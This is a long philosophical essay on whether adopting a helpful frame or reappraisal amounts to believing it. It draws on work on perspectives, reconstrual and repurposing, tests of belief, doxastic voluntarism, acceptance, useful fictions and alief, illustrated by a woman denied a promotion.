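# Adopting a Useful Perspective Without Believing It: Belief, Behaviour and Honesty

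## What is an interpretive frame, and what would show that someone believes it?

An interpretive frame is a description, image or slogan that prompts people to notice, explain and respond to something in a particular way. Someone who calls her old job a jail is using one, and so is a coach who tells a nervous runner that nerves are fuel. People often adopt a frame because it helps them, without carefully checking whether it is accurate. Psychologists study one version of this called *reappraisal*, in which people change how they think about a situation to change how they feel about it. It is less clear whether a new frame changes what a person believes, only how she behaves, or something in between. The answer matters for honesty too, since friends, therapists and now language models all suggest frames that may be inaccurate.

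An employer refuses a woman a promotion without giving a reason, and she concludes that the managers think she is not good enough. Four people try to help. A colleague tells her, "The budget was cut. It was not about you." Her mentor points out, "Your reviewer praised two of your three projects." Her sister says, "You keep the free evenings you said you wanted." A friend suggests, "Read this as the middle chapter of a novel."

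Each of these is a *reframe*, an alternative frame for a situation she already sees in another way. The colleague offers a factual reframe, a rival claim about what happened. The mentor offers an emphasis reframe, which draws attention to some true facts rather than others. Her sister offers a value reframe, which does not dispute the facts but changes the goals by which the woman judges them. The friend offers a make-believe reframe, something to imagine, without claiming that it is true.

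### How a frame changes what someone sees

In *Perspectives and Frames in Pursuit of Ultimate Understanding*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2019) distinguishes frames, perspectives and characterizations, which everyday talk of "seeing it that way" runs together. A *frame* is some words, a diagram or a cartoon that, under its intended interpretation, expresses a perspective. The words can do this whether they are true, as with a telling detail about someone's past, or false, as with an apocryphal anecdote. A *perspective* is an open-ended disposition to interpret things in a certain way. Applying it to a particular subject produces a *characterization*, an intuitive picture of that subject in which facts, images and feelings fit together.

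In the promotion case, the friend's remark about the novel is the frame. The perspective is a readiness to treat setbacks as turns in a plot, which would also apply to a broken engagement or a failed exam. Here it produces a characterization of this one refusal, perhaps as the point where the heroine finds out what she wants.

Camp describes the structure of a characterization along two dimensions, prominence and centrality. *Prominence* is how readily a feature comes to notice and to memory. It depends on how strongly the feature stands out from its background and on how useful it is for classifying the thing in question, as the shape of a snake's pupils might be for someone who wants to know whether the snake is poisonous. *Centrality* is how much a feature explains. A rough measure is how much the rest of the characterization would have to change if one dropped the feature. A feature can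 be prominent without being central. Donald Trump's hair, for example, may be very prominent in someone's picture of him but explain nothing.

Before anyone spoke to her, the reviewer's criticism of her third project was prominent in the woman's picture of the refusal. Her central thought was that the managers do not rate her, and it connected the criticism with a curt email and an awkward silence in the lift. The mentor's reframe mainly changes what is prominent, by drawing attention to the two praised projects. The colleague instead challenges the central thought. If money was the reason for the refusal, the curt email may have come from an embarrassed manager rather than a contemptuous one, and the silence in the lift may also have been embarrassment. Camp stresses that characterizing is holistic in this way. A change to one feature can change how many others relate to each other, and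 the same gesture can look threatening or merely awkward depending on how one characterizes the person who makes it.

The woman can bring this about by choice only up to a point, since Camp claims that characterizing is "partly but not entirely under voluntary control." She can direct her attention to the praise, rehearse the budget explanation, and try to think as the heroine of a novel would. But Camp compares what follows to the perception of ambiguous drawings, where a viewer can look for the second figure and may or may not see it. The new picture can appear suddenly or gradually. Mood, wording and company also shift people's characterizations without their noticing, and occasionally against their will.

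It follows that agreeing with a characterization is different from having it, so asking someone whether she agrees with a frame will not reveal whether it shapes her thinking. Camp holds that reflective endorsement is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a characterization. In her example of endorsement without uptake, a student who first meets Feynman diagrams, the physicists' drawings of particle interactions, accepts that they are apt but cannot yet think with them. Conversely, a person can reject a slur and still find that the stereotype behind it colours her view of someone. So the woman might be convinced by the budget explanation and still feel judged whenever her manager's name appears on her phone. Or she might find the novel idea silly and catch herself, a week later, wondering what this chapter is setting up.

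A perspective also doesn't require any particular belief. Camp cites Pew Research Center surveys of American evangelicals. In 2008, 51% of evangelical Christians said that religions other than Christianity can lead to eternal life, but in 2011, 95% of evangelical leaders said such views were incompatible with being a good evangelical. In Camp's view, the dissenters still belong because they notice, care about and explain much of the world in the same ways as more orthodox evangelicals.

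Perspectives do shape beliefs, though, because they influence which facts seem to need explaining and which evidence looks unreliable. Yumuşak (2024), in *What's in a perspective?*, likewise holds that perspectives guide belief without consisting of beliefs, but finds Camp's account incomplete. A serial harasser could be as alert as a feminist to how colleagues treat women, and even share her sense of what counts as harassment, and still be her adversary. Their shared habits of interpretation do not explain why they clash. Yumuşak proposes that social perspectives such as feminism consist of the questions that organise a person's inquiries. The proposal does not concern private ways of coping, but it carries over to them fairly well. A woman who thinks that she failed asks what is wrong with her, whereas one who has taken up the budget frame asks when the money will come back. They will look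 for different information, and may well end up with different beliefs even if they began with the same ones.

### Changing the picture and changing the goal

In *Reappraising Reappraisal*, the psychologists Uusberg, Taxer and colleagues (2019) draw a different distinction. They start from the idea that an emotion reflects a comparison between a person's construal of a situation and her goals. She can alter the result by changing the construal, which they call *reconstrual*, or by changing the goals, which they call *repurposing*. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Electrocortical Effects of Repurposing and Reconstrual on the Regulation of Disgust*, describe the construal as how the world is and the goals as how one wants it to be. They give the example of a photograph of red spots on a hand. They classify seeing the spots as fading marks on healing skin as reconstrual, and seeing them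 as a traveller's tattoos, one for each island conquered, as repurposing.

The factual reframe is a clear case of reconstrual, because the budget explanation replaces one account of the refusal with another. The value reframe is a clear case of repurposing, because her sister brings back a goal that the woman had mentioned and then lost sight of.

The emphasis reframe is harder to classify. It resembles a mild reconstrual because it changes the weight given to each fact but not the facts themselves, though the coding rules in Tappo (2025), *Tajumuutuse ja tahtemuutuse kui ümbertõlgendamise strateegiate võrdlus*, a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, would often count it as repurposing. Tappo codes a response as reconstrual if it changes the writer's view of other people's motives, or of how bad the situation is, how it came about or how it will go on. A response counts as repurposing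 if the writer finds a reason why the situation is good after all, sees a chance to grow, or dismisses the original aim. "Two of your three projects" could be reconstrual, if it reports that things are less bad than they looked, or repurposing, if it gives a reason to be pleased.

The make-believe reframe fits worst. In the example of the traveller's tattoos, the image states no goal, and it is unclear why imagining a history for the spots should count as changing what the viewer wants. The novel frame is similarly mixed. The woman imagines her situation as a chapter, with more to come, but she also changes what would count as its going well, because a good story needs setbacks that a good year does not.

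Tappo ran into these difficulties with 2,026 interpretations from 475 people, who had responded to two short scenes, one about stern interviewers and one about a boss who sends work back with an error in it. Two coders sorted a first batch of 50 responses and agreed only moderately on reconstrual and rather poorly on repurposing. After they discussed the results and refined the rules, their agreement on another 50 rose to a kappa of 0.66 for reconstrual and 0.52 for repurposing, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Between 25% and 30% of responses used both strategies. The participants' own ratings of whether they had changed their view of the situation, or of what it offered them, had no detectable relation to the coders' decisions. The distinction seems sound in theory, but real reframes often mix the two strategies, and people are poor judges of which one they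 have used.

You can't tell from either category whether someone believes the reframe. Tappo's participants rated how sure they would be that each way of thinking matched reality, and the coders' labels did not predict those ratings. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people wrote their own reframes and may have left out the ones they found unbelievable. Other taxonomies don't help with this either. In *Data-driven classification of interpersonal reappraisals reveals eight distinct reappraisal strategies*, Herderich, Li and Goldenberg used a clustering method to sort 1,521 reframes that people had written for a stranger into eight techniques, with names such as "external justification", "normalizing", "positive repurposing" and "humor". The budget explanation would presumably fall under external justification whether it was true, false or a kind guess.

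The distinction between reconstrual and repurposing gives some guidance on where to look for a belief. A reconstrual normally contains a claim about the situation that could be false, whereas with a repurposing it is usually doubtful whether the person really cares about the substitute goal.

### Four tests of belief

Philosophers have no agreed checklist for belief, but four tests cover much of what people mean when they say that someone really believes something. The budget claim illustrates each one.

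1. *It holds across situations.* The woman takes the budget to be the reason at her desk, at a family dinner and awake at three in the morning, and not only while she is writing a civil email to her manager.
2. *It feeds inference and bets.* If money was the obstacle, her peers probably got no promotions either, and she should apply again when the money returns. A believer draws such conclusions and stakes something on them.
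3. *It yields to counter-evidence.* If she learns that her department promoted two other people the same month, her confidence drops.
4. *She asserts it sincerely when nothing hangs on it.* A stranger on a train asks what happened. She has nothing to gain from any particular answer, and she says it was the budget.

The demand for stability is related to Camp's contrast between characterizations and concepts. Concepts let a person represent the same thing on Monday and on Friday, which is necessary for holding the same belief on both days or changing one's mind about it in between. Characterizations are much less stable, and can change with the order in which someone hears the facts.

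Bets can measure a person's *credence*, which is their degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. If the woman's credence in the budget explanation is *p*, a ticket that pays £100 if the finance records confirm it is worth roughly £100 × *p* to her. Suppose she says she is 90% sure but would not pay £40 for the ticket. A dislike of gambling might explain part of that gap, but only a strong dislike would explain all of it.

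Any one of these tests can mislead. Some beliefs hardly yield to evidence. A man who is certain that his neighbour hates him may read every kindness as a trick, and it would be odd to conclude that he does not believe it. An engineer who assumes the worst load on a bridge draws inferences from that assumption all day without believing that the load will ever occur. (Philosophers call this *acceptance*, and distinguish it from make-believe, which is only imagining that something is so.) People can also sincerely assert something and live quite differently. The pattern across all four tests therefore matters more than any single result, and a mixed pattern is informative too. If the woman reasons from the budget explanation whenever she deals with her manager, but would not bet on it and drops it at home, she is probably using it as a premise to get through the working day.

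Applying the tests also requires a claim to test, and for three of the four reframes the interesting claim differs from the one the speaker makes.

| Reframe | What the words claim | What she might come to believe as a result |
|---|---|---|
| "The budget was cut, it was not about you" | Money was the reason for the refusal | Her work was good enough |
| "Your reviewer praised two of your three projects" | The reviewer praised two projects | The review was favourable on the whole |
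| "You keep the free evenings you said you wanted" | She keeps her evenings | The evenings matter more to her than the post |
| "Read this as the middle chapter of a novel" | Nothing | Things will get better later |

She already believed the mentor's statement before the mentor made it. That doesn't settle whether the review was favourable overall, and it may not have been if the promotion depended on the third project. The novel frame isn't a factual claim, but middle chapters lead to an ending, and a person who uses the frame for long enough may start to expect a good one. A reframe can therefore be true, or not be a claim at all, and still leave someone with a false belief.

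### Inner assent or a pattern of living

How much weight each test deserves depends on what belief is. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, describes a view he calls intellectualism, on which sincere endorsement on reflection is enough, or nearly enough, for belief. He quotes Saul Kripke's principle that a normal speaker who sincerely and reflectively assents to a sentence believes what it expresses. He also quotes L. Jonathan Cohen's definition of belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, whether or not one is willing to act on it. Schwitzgebel himself holds that to believe something fully is to be disposed to act, react, reason and feel as though it were true, in unguarded moments as well as thoughtful ones.

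Schwitzgebel's main example is Daniel, a graduate student who sincerely says that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as professors and engineers. Daniel tips generously and argues the point with his uncle. But he defers to well-dressed people, his friendliness to a restaurant busser comes across as condescending, and he has to work at feeling what he says. An intellectualist will say that Daniel believes in equal respect and has some bad habits. Schwitzgebel answers neither yes nor no. He calls Daniel's state "in-betweenish" and suggests the word *judgment* for the part of it that Daniel endorses. Another character, Kennedy, sincerely says that money matters little above a basic income, but her choices and emotional reactions suggest otherwise. The woman who was passed over for promotion is in much the same position when she agrees that her free evenings are what she really wanted,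 then spends them reading job advertisements.

The two views also disagree about the reverse case, which matters more for chosen frames. Suppose the woman gives the budget explanation a credence of only 0.2 but decides to act on it anyway. For months she bears no grudge, plans her next application around the financial year and feels little hurt when the subject comes up. On the intellectualist view, she clearly does not believe the explanation, and only her behaviour has changed. On Schwitzgebel's view, she has some of the dispositions that make up the belief and lacks others, so the difference between changing her behaviour and changing her belief is a matter of degree.

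Schwitzgebel thinks ordinary usage of "belief" is loose enough to allow either his view or intellectualism in cases like Daniel's, so philosophers have to decide which serves them better. He argues that such a central word should refer to what matters most, and that how people generally live matters more than what they would say on reflection. He also argues that an intellectualist definition makes it too easy for people to think well of themselves. Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman instead prefer to say that people like Daniel do believe what they endorse, and to explain the contrary behaviour by habit, association or other states that fall short of belief. Schwitzgebel admits that his view has a drawback. When people report their own beliefs, they are usually saying what they would endorse, and on his view Daniel's simple "yes, I believe that" is not quite right.

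That drawback is larger where honesty is at issue. Whether the colleague lied about the budget depends mostly on what he judged to be true when he spoke, and much less on how he generally lives. Schwitzgebel allows exceptions when there is a practical reason to focus on endorsement, and judging whether someone lied looks like a good candidate. For the woman who hears the reframe and lives with it, the dispositional view seems more useful, because on that view her word is not final.

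Even so, someone can act on a frame without believing it even a little. The relevant dispositions include surprise, inference and willingness to bet, and acting cheerful for the manager's benefit involves very few of them. Camp says something similar about perspectives. The wider the range of contexts in which someone responds in a given way, the more plausible it is that the perspective is her own, and there is not always a principled answer to whether she has only tried it on. But someone can have a perspective without believing a particular claim that fits it. The woman could come to view her employer generously, at home as well as at work, and keep her credence in the budget cut at 0.2. If she then found out that the budget had grown that year, she would have no reason to be surprised, as she would if she had come to believe her colleague.

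## Can a person decide to believe a frame?

The woman who missed her promotion would sleep better if she believed that the budget was to blame. Suppose she gives that explanation a credence of 0.2 and tries to believe it because doing so would help her. *Doxastic voluntarism* is the view that people can, at least sometimes, believe at will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) reports that contemporary authors widely reject the idea of direct control, the power to believe something just by deciding to. They agree much less about why she would fail, and the explanation affects what she can do instead.

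### Williams on aiming at truth

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that people cannot believe at will in "Deciding to Believe" (1973), which Hieronymi discusses at length in *Believing at Will* (2009). Most people happen to be unable to blush at will, Williams says, but it is easy to imagine someone who can do it as readily as others hold their breath. He thinks belief is different, because beliefs aim at truth. If someone could believe at will that a budget had been cut, they could believe it whether or not it had been.

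*Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, separates two arguments in what Williams says next. One is that, before she acts, she would have to set out to believe in the cut whether or not it happened, and it is unclear whether she could think of what she was about to produce as a belief.

The other argument concerns what happens after she acquires the belief. Suppose she succeeds, and remembers that she gave herself this belief last Tuesday in order to sleep. Williams thinks she could not remember that and still regard the budget cut as something she takes to be true. She would therefore have to forget each success, and so could never learn that she had the ability. But Williams assumes that a person who can believe at will must know that she can.

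Jonathan Bennett answered with an imaginary community called Credam. Its members occasionally will themselves to believe something for which they already saw some evidence, and then forget how they came by the belief. If someone later tells a Credamite what he did, he either rejects the story or loses the belief. Credamites still know that they sometimes do this, although they can never point to a present belief as an example. Forgetting is similar, as the handout points out. People know that they forget things, but they can't name a fact that they have currently forgotten.

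The argument about the moment before the act has a gap as well. It assumes that anyone who believes at will can do so regardless of the truth, but a voluntarist might claim only that people can choose what to believe when the evidence is inconclusive. "Regardless" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the woman wills herself to believe the cut happened without caring whether it did, or that she wills herself to have a belief for which it doesn't matter whether the cut happened. The second is much odder, and the argument shows that she must fail only if "regardless" is read that way.

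Bennett nevertheless thought that Williams had reached the right conclusion, and admitted that he could not find a better argument for it.

### Why a reward is the wrong kind of reason

In *Controlling Attitudes*, Hieronymi (2004) gives her own argument, which does not depend on memory. She describes belief as a commitment that leaves a person answerable to certain questions. If someone believes that the butler did it, others can ask what she thinks shows that he did. That question would be out of place if she were only supposing it for the sake of argument.

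Suppose that a mob will kill a woman unless she testifies convincingly that the butler is guilty. She is a terrible liar, so believing him guilty would save her life. *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (Hieronymi, 2005) uses this case to distinguish whether the butler is guilty from whether it would be good to believe that he is. The butler's wish for revenge bears on the first question, but the threat bears only on the second. The woman can find the threat completely convincing and still end up with only a strong wish to believe, or a plan to get herself to believe. The same is true of other rewards for believing, such as a cash prize or a good night's sleep.

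In Hieronymi's view, the Credamites are making themselves believe, very quickly. She compares this to making soup. Someone who decides to make soup is immediately committed to dirtying a pot, and others can ask her whether it is worth it even if she never reaches the stove. The soup itself is only the product. If a Credamite's power failed just after he decided to believe something, others could ask him why he wanted the belief, but not why he thinks it is true, because he wouldn't think so yet. His belief, like the soup, would have been a product.

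Hieronymi allows that a creature with the right psychology could produce a belief just by deciding to, but she denies that believing could itself be an action that someone performs for a reward.

This explains the difficulty better than Williams does, but it applies unevenly to the four reframes. It plainly applies to the colleague's budget explanation, since sleeping better has no bearing on what happened to the money. The mentor's advice is easier to follow, because turning one's attention to the praise is an action, and its usefulness is a good reason to do it. Imagining is similar. Hieronymi observes that being asked to imagine something can be a good reason to imagine it, so the woman can take up the novel frame because it helps. Her sister's reframe is harder, because wanting has the same ambiguity as believing. A player may want to win because winning leads to the championship. She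 may also have a different sort of reason, which is that her teammates would be offended if she didn't care. Similarly, the woman may see that it would be convenient to care more about her evenings than about the post, and still not do so.

### Getting to a belief by a route

Nearly everyone agrees that people can bring about beliefs indirectly. William Alston's classification, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, runs from things a person can do at will, such as picturing a pink elephant, to things a person can only influence. Results that require one simple act and the right circumstances fall in between. For example, someone who wants to believe that the lights are on in his office can flip the switch.

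The woman cannot change last year's budget, but she could phone a friend in the finance department to ask about it. Hieronymi describes a similar case, in which someone who cannot sleep for worry calls friends to check that they got home through a storm. Wanting to sleep is a good reason to call, but it is not evidence for any particular answer, and the call may bring bad news. If the friend in finance says that the budget grew, the woman will find the comforting belief harder to hold than before.

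In the *Pensées* (1670), Blaise Pascal recommends a method for reaching a belief chosen in advance. He argues that a person should wager that God exists, because she has everything to gain and nothing to lose. Heuer remarks in *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons* that the prospect of winning seems to be the wrong kind of reason for believing. Pascal anticipates a similar objection when his imagined reader protests that he is made in such a way that he cannot believe. Pascal tells him to work on his passions instead of looking for more proofs, and says that belief will follow if he does what believers did when they began, such as taking holy water and having masses said.

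The reader therefore decides how to live, and his belief changes later, if it changes at all. Alston calls this influence because the method is too unreliable to count as control. Whether conduct produces belief is a question for experiments. The woman could similarly behave at work as though money had been the obstacle, and have lunch with the people who complain about the budget. After six months she might well believe it. But if she remembers that she chose those people for what they would say, she has a reason to discount what she heard, and she faces Williams's problem again in a milder form.

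Richard Holton describes a more promising route to belief in "Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe" (1994). In a drama-class exercise, a person stands in a circle with her eyes shut and lets herself fall, and the others catch her. She can decide to trust them without first believing that they will catch her. A shopkeeper can likewise decide to trust a new employee with the till after learning that he was convicted of petty theft. On Holton's account, trusting someone involves relying on them and being ready to feel betrayed, not just disappointed, if they let you down. Someone who decides to trust a friend to speak sincerely and knowledgeably may then come to believe what the friend says.

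This fits the colleague's reframe. The woman cannot decide to believe that the budget was cut, but she can decide to take her colleague's word for it, stop cross-checking and plan accordingly. If he is in a position to know, his word is also evidence, unlike Pascal's holy water. But this works only if he is telling her that the budget was cut. If he says only that it might help to think of it that way, she can trust him completely and still have no more reason to believe in the cut.

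### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

William James, who opposed W. K. Clifford's rule against believing anything on insufficient evidence, drew attention to a different kind of case, in which the facts depend on the belief. In "The Sentiment of Rationality", a climber in the Alps can escape only by a dangerous leap he has never tried before. If he is confident, he jumps well and probably lives, but if he doubts himself, he hesitates and falls.

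The climber can have good reason to jump without believing that he will succeed. Jackson (2020), in *Belief, Faith, and Hope*, adapts the example to a lost hiker at a crevice, who ought to act as if she will make it even though she probably won't, because jumping is her only chance of survival. Belief matters only because confidence improves the jump, and the accuracy of a belief about the chance of success depends on how large that improvement is.

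If a climber's chance of success is 0.3 + 0.5*r*, where *r* is her credence that she will succeed, then her credence is accurate when *r* = 0.3 + 0.5*r*, so *r* = 0.6. If she raises her credence to 0.9, her chance rises from 0.6 to 0.75, but she is overconfident by 0.15. If she notices this and lowers her credence to 0.75, her chance falls to 0.675, and further corrections take her back towards 0.6. Certainty would give her the best chance, 0.8, but also the largest overestimate.

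Now suppose instead that confidence works like a switch. Her chance is 0.2 if her credence is below one half, and 0.8 otherwise.

| Her credence | Chance if confidence helps gradually | Chance if confidence works like a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the switch case, credences of 0.2 and 0.8 are both accurate. The climber would be right whether she timidly expected to fail or boldly expected to succeed, so facts about the crevice and her legs don't determine which attitude she should take.

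J. David Velleman finds the same structure in ordinary decisions. In "Epistemic Freedom" (1989), he treats an intention as a kind of belief about what one will do, which tends to make itself true. Someone who thinks "I'll walk home" generally walks, and if she had thought "I'll take the bus", she would have taken it. She can think either without going against her evidence, because thinking it gives her good evidence for it. Velleman argues that this freedom explains why the future feels open to people when they decide, and that they can have it even if their actions are causally determined.

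Rae Langton worries in "Intention as Faith" (2004) that Velleman's agent, like James's climber, believes before having the evidence, which looks more like faith than knowledge. Gregory Antill, another critic of Velleman, argues in "Epistemic Freedom Revisited" (2020) that acquiring a belief that will turn out true is a different aim from believing what is true, and that only the first would leave a person free to choose. By contrast, Rik Peels argues in "Believing at Will Is Possible" (2015) that people can believe at will when they know that the truth of a claim depends on their believing it. Even Hieronymi allows that, in unusual cases, whether a belief is worth having can bear on whether it is true.

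The switch case shows that the evidence can permit two different answers, but it is less clear that it lets the climber choose between them. Her wish to survive is still not evidence that she will. Her chance of surviving depends on how confident she is when she jumps, and she may have evidence about that too. If she has lost her nerve on every previous climb, the evidence favours 0.2, although 0.8 would have been accurate if she had believed it. She could try to calm herself by picturing the landing, but she would then be managing her belief indirectly again.

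Real cases of this kind are also likely to be rare. Two different credences can both be accurate only if the chance rises by as much as the credence does from one to the other. In the switch case both rise by 0.6. Suppose that a runner's chance of a personal best goes from 0.30 if she is sure she will fail to 0.35 if she is sure she will succeed. Only one credence is accurate for her, at about 0.32, and the coach who tells her that nerves are fuel cannot change that by much. The budget explanation is not self-fulfilling, because what the woman believes now cannot alter last year's accounts, though her chances in the next round of promotions may depend a little on her confidence.

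### What people think they can choose

Philosophers who deny that people can believe at will often cite their own failed attempts. Alston reported that he could not make himself believe that the United States is still a British colony, even for $500 million. In *Choosing and Refusing*, Turri, Rose and Buckwalter (2018) instead put the question to ordinary people in seven online experiments.

One of their stories resembles choosing a frame. Mrs. Platters hears on the radio that people are more satisfied with their lives when they believe that humans will discover intelligent extraterrestrials within their lifetime. She wants to be more satisfied, so she chooses to believe that this will happen. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave an average rating of 6.0 to the statement that she can choose to believe this. Other participants read versions about nine other mental states, including knowing,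 wanting and intending, and none scored higher. In a version where a governor requires his staff to believe that a bill will pass, belief averaged 5.58, again the highest of the ten.

The evidence made surprisingly little difference. In another experiment, a man called Malcolm reads a weather forecast and either chooses or refuses to believe that it will rain on his party. When the chance of rain was 5% and he chose to believe it would rain, participants gave a rating of 5.63 to the statement that he believes it will rain. When the chance was 95% and he refused, they gave it 2.54. Participants were undecided, at 3.94, only when Malcolm saw what looked like raindrops at the window and refused to believe in them.

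Turri and colleagues conclude that voluntary belief is conceptually possible and probably happens. Their results are some evidence against the view that the idea is absurd, but the participants may have just taken the characters at their word. In the governor story, people agreed that Mrs. Platters *can* choose to believe, but when asked whether she now *does* believe because of that choice, their answers were not reliably above the midpoint. In the extraterrestrials story they were, at 4.97. In the last experiment, participants could tick several verbs for a man who responds to a rousing speech. When he said that he chose to "believe", 95% ticked "believes" and 37% ticked "accepts". When he said that he chose to "accept", 67% ticked "believes" and 77% ticked "accepts". A majority still credited him with belief, as Turri and colleagues stress, but the answers clearly changed with his choice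 of word, and participants were not asked whether he would bet on what he said he believed or accepted. Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt (2023), in *Are we pre-theoretically committed to doxastic voluntarism?*, also report new experiments, and argue that everyday talk of choosing beliefs is compatible with the standard view that people cannot believe at will.

People also think others are more able to change their beliefs than they are themselves. *People Judge Others to Have More Voluntary Control Over Beliefs* (Cusimano and Goodwin, 2020) found this across seven studies. It held for both strangers and people close to the participants, whether or not the other person agreed with them. According to PsyPost's *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs*, participants judging others tended to fall back on general ideas such as "Anyone can choose to believe anything." Cusimano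 told PsyPost that the feeling of having little control is probably closer to the truth, although he does not regard the question as settled. If he is right, people who offer reframes will tend to overestimate how easily the listener can believe them. The colleague may think the woman is being stubborn about the budget when she has tried to believe him and can't.

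## What can a chosen frame be, if it is not a belief?

The woman still can't believe her colleague, but she has to email her manager on Monday, and she could write as if the budget had been to blame. Philosophers have described several attitudes that might allow this, in which a claim or picture guides what someone does or notices without her believing it. These attitudes overlap, and some philosophers doubt that all of them exist.

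### Acceptance

The obvious candidate is *acceptance*, which L. Jonathan Cohen defined as a policy of using a claim as a premise in some setting, both in reasoning and in choosing how to act, even if the claim does not feel true. *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting* (Engel, 1998) repeats Cohen's example of a lawyer who believes his client is guilty but accepts, when pleading before the jury, that the client is innocent. Unlike belief, acceptance is voluntary, and its aim is success rather than truth.

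Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, treats belief as a set of tendencies. Someone who believes a claim tends to affirm it when asked, draw conclusions from it, act on it and feel surprised if it turns out false. She also tends to feel that the claim is true whenever she considers it, and Alston thinks this feeling is the main thing acceptance lacks. In his example of acceptance, the captain of an American football defence judges that the other team will most likely run the ball through the middle, and he lines up his team for that play without feeling sure.

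On Alston's account, someone who accepts a proposition can still tend to be surprised if it turns out to be false. This fits the captain, because his evidence favours what he accepts, but not Cohen's lawyer, who would hardly be surprised by a confession. Alston denies that the captain could have accepted that the quarterback would run the wrong way. On his account, then, a woman who gives the budget explanation a credence of 0.2 may be unable to accept it, though she could still adopt it as a working assumption. On Cohen's account, she can accept it.

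Michael Bratman's examples, several of which Paglieri quotes in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, show how narrow the context can be. A man planning building work is unsure whether he can afford to do it all at once, so he takes it for granted that every contractor will charge the top of his range. If three contractors each quote £10,000 to £20,000, he plans on £60,000, though he might bet on a final bill of £45,000. Another man's close friend is accused of a terrible crime. He takes his friend's innocence for granted when he plans a dinner party, but thinks he should not do so on a jury. The woman could likewise assume good faith when she writes to her manager, and drop the assumption when she decides whether to look for another job.

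Bas van Fraassen uses the word "acceptance" in a rather different sense. He argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a scientist can accept a theory without believing in the unobservable things it describes. She believes only that it is *empirically adequate*, meaning that it is right about everything observable, and she commits herself to tackling new phenomena with its concepts. This might suit someone who talks about her "inner critic" because it helps her predict when she will fall silent in meetings, but who doesn't believe there is a critic inside her. It doesn't help with the budget explanation, because a budget cut leaves memos and accounts that people can read, so an explanation that was right about everything observable would be right about the cut too. Paglieri makes the general point that it is hard to accept an ordinary factual statement in van Fraassen's sense without also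 believing it.

### Does acceptance need belief after all?

Clarke (2000), in *The Possibility of Acceptance Without Belief*, denies that anyone can accept a claim without believing it. One of his examples is accepting that a table is four feet long but not believing that it is. This sounds odd, but perhaps only because the example includes no reason to do so. A removal man who thinks a table is about three foot ten, but plans for four feet to be safe, seems to accept a length he does not believe.

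Engel takes a milder view, that acceptance always rests on belief. A man who carries an umbrella because he accepts that it will rain would not do so unless he already thought rain likely. Engel says that even the lawyer accepts his client's innocence because he believes him guilty, since otherwise he would not need to accept it. But this shows only that acceptance depends on some belief, not that it depends on believing the thing accepted. Engel's own lawyer believes the opposite of what he accepts, so the woman can accept her frame without believing it.

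Paglieri's objection, that beliefs and goals already explain Bratman's cases, is harder to answer. The builder believes that costs could reach the top of the range, though he thinks it unlikely, and he badly wants to avoid financial trouble. That is enough to make him cautious. The removal man might just believe that the table is no more than four feet long.

The same treatment works for Monday's email. Suppose a friendly email gains the woman 100 if money was the obstacle and loses her 10 in pride if the managers look down on her. With a credence of 0.2 in the budget explanation, its expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12, so she should send it. Now suppose turning down a job elsewhere would gain her 100 if money was the obstacle and lose her 50 if it was not. The expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20, so she should not turn the job down. She acts on the budget explanation when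 deciding about the email but not when deciding about the job, yet her credence stays the same and she needs no further attitude.

Still, hardly anyone makes such calculations before each email. A policy of treating money as the reason spares her the trouble, and it may also keep her real opinion from souring her tone. Paglieri reaches a similar view. He suggests that accepting a claim means being ready to act on it *if* certain conditions hold, whereas believing it means being ready to act on it regardless. On his account, the woman has the same readiness at home as at work, but she acts on it only when dealing with her manager. Whether or not this counts as a separate attitude, she can use the explanation while still thinking it is probably false.

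### Useful fictions

In *The Philosophy of "As If"* (1911), Hans Vaihinger distinguished hypotheses from *fictions*, which are ideas that people use although they know them to be false. Scientists propose a hypothesis in the hope of confirming it, but nobody tries to confirm a fiction, which is justified only by its usefulness. One of his examples is Adam Smith's economics. On Vaihinger's reading, Smith treated people as if they acted only from self-interest. Smith knew that people have other motives, but leaving them out let him work out consequences that those motives would have obscured.

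It is hard to know which of the fiction's consequences to keep. If the woman's refusal is the middle chapter of a novel, then there is more to come, which is true enough, but it also follows that an author has planned the ending, which is false. Nothing in the fiction shows which consequence is true, so she has to rely on what she believes about her actual life.

Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, describes how beliefs and imaginings normally interact. If people imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat, they will probably go on to imagine it sinking, because they believe that the statue is marble and that marble sinks. They do not come to believe that it is sinking, or they would call the Italian coastguard. So people draw on their beliefs to fill in what they imagine, but they do not use what they imagine as information in the same way. (Van Leeuwen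 allows that imagining can affect belief by other routes.)

He also cites an experiment by Golomb and Kuersten, in which adults pretended to have a picnic with children and used a piece of Playdough as a cookie. When the adult actually bit into it, the children were surprised and even disconcerted, so they had evidently known throughout that it was Playdough. If adults can also keep track of what is real while they pretend, the woman can think like the heroine of a novel while she rides the bus and still know that no author is planning a promotion for her.

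### Responses that ignore belief

In *Alief and Belief* (2007), Gendler introduces the term *alief* for a state that combines a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, joined by association. Something in a person's surroundings or body sets it off, whatever she believes. Gendler's example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that juts 70 feet from the rim, 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. The visitors who step onto it believe it will hold, but some cling to the side anyway. Gendler describes the content of their alief as "Really high up, long long way down. Not a safe place to be!"

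A chosen frame could work through alief, because people can choose the cue for an automatic response even though they can't choose the response itself, such as feeling dizzy. Gendler describes setting her watch five minutes fast. She remembers that the watch is wrong and has no doubt that the time is really 9:40, but seeing 9:45 makes her hurry. A slogan could work in the same way. If a runner has repeated "nerves are fuel" before enough good races, the words may steady her at the start line even if she thinks the physiology behind them is nonsense.

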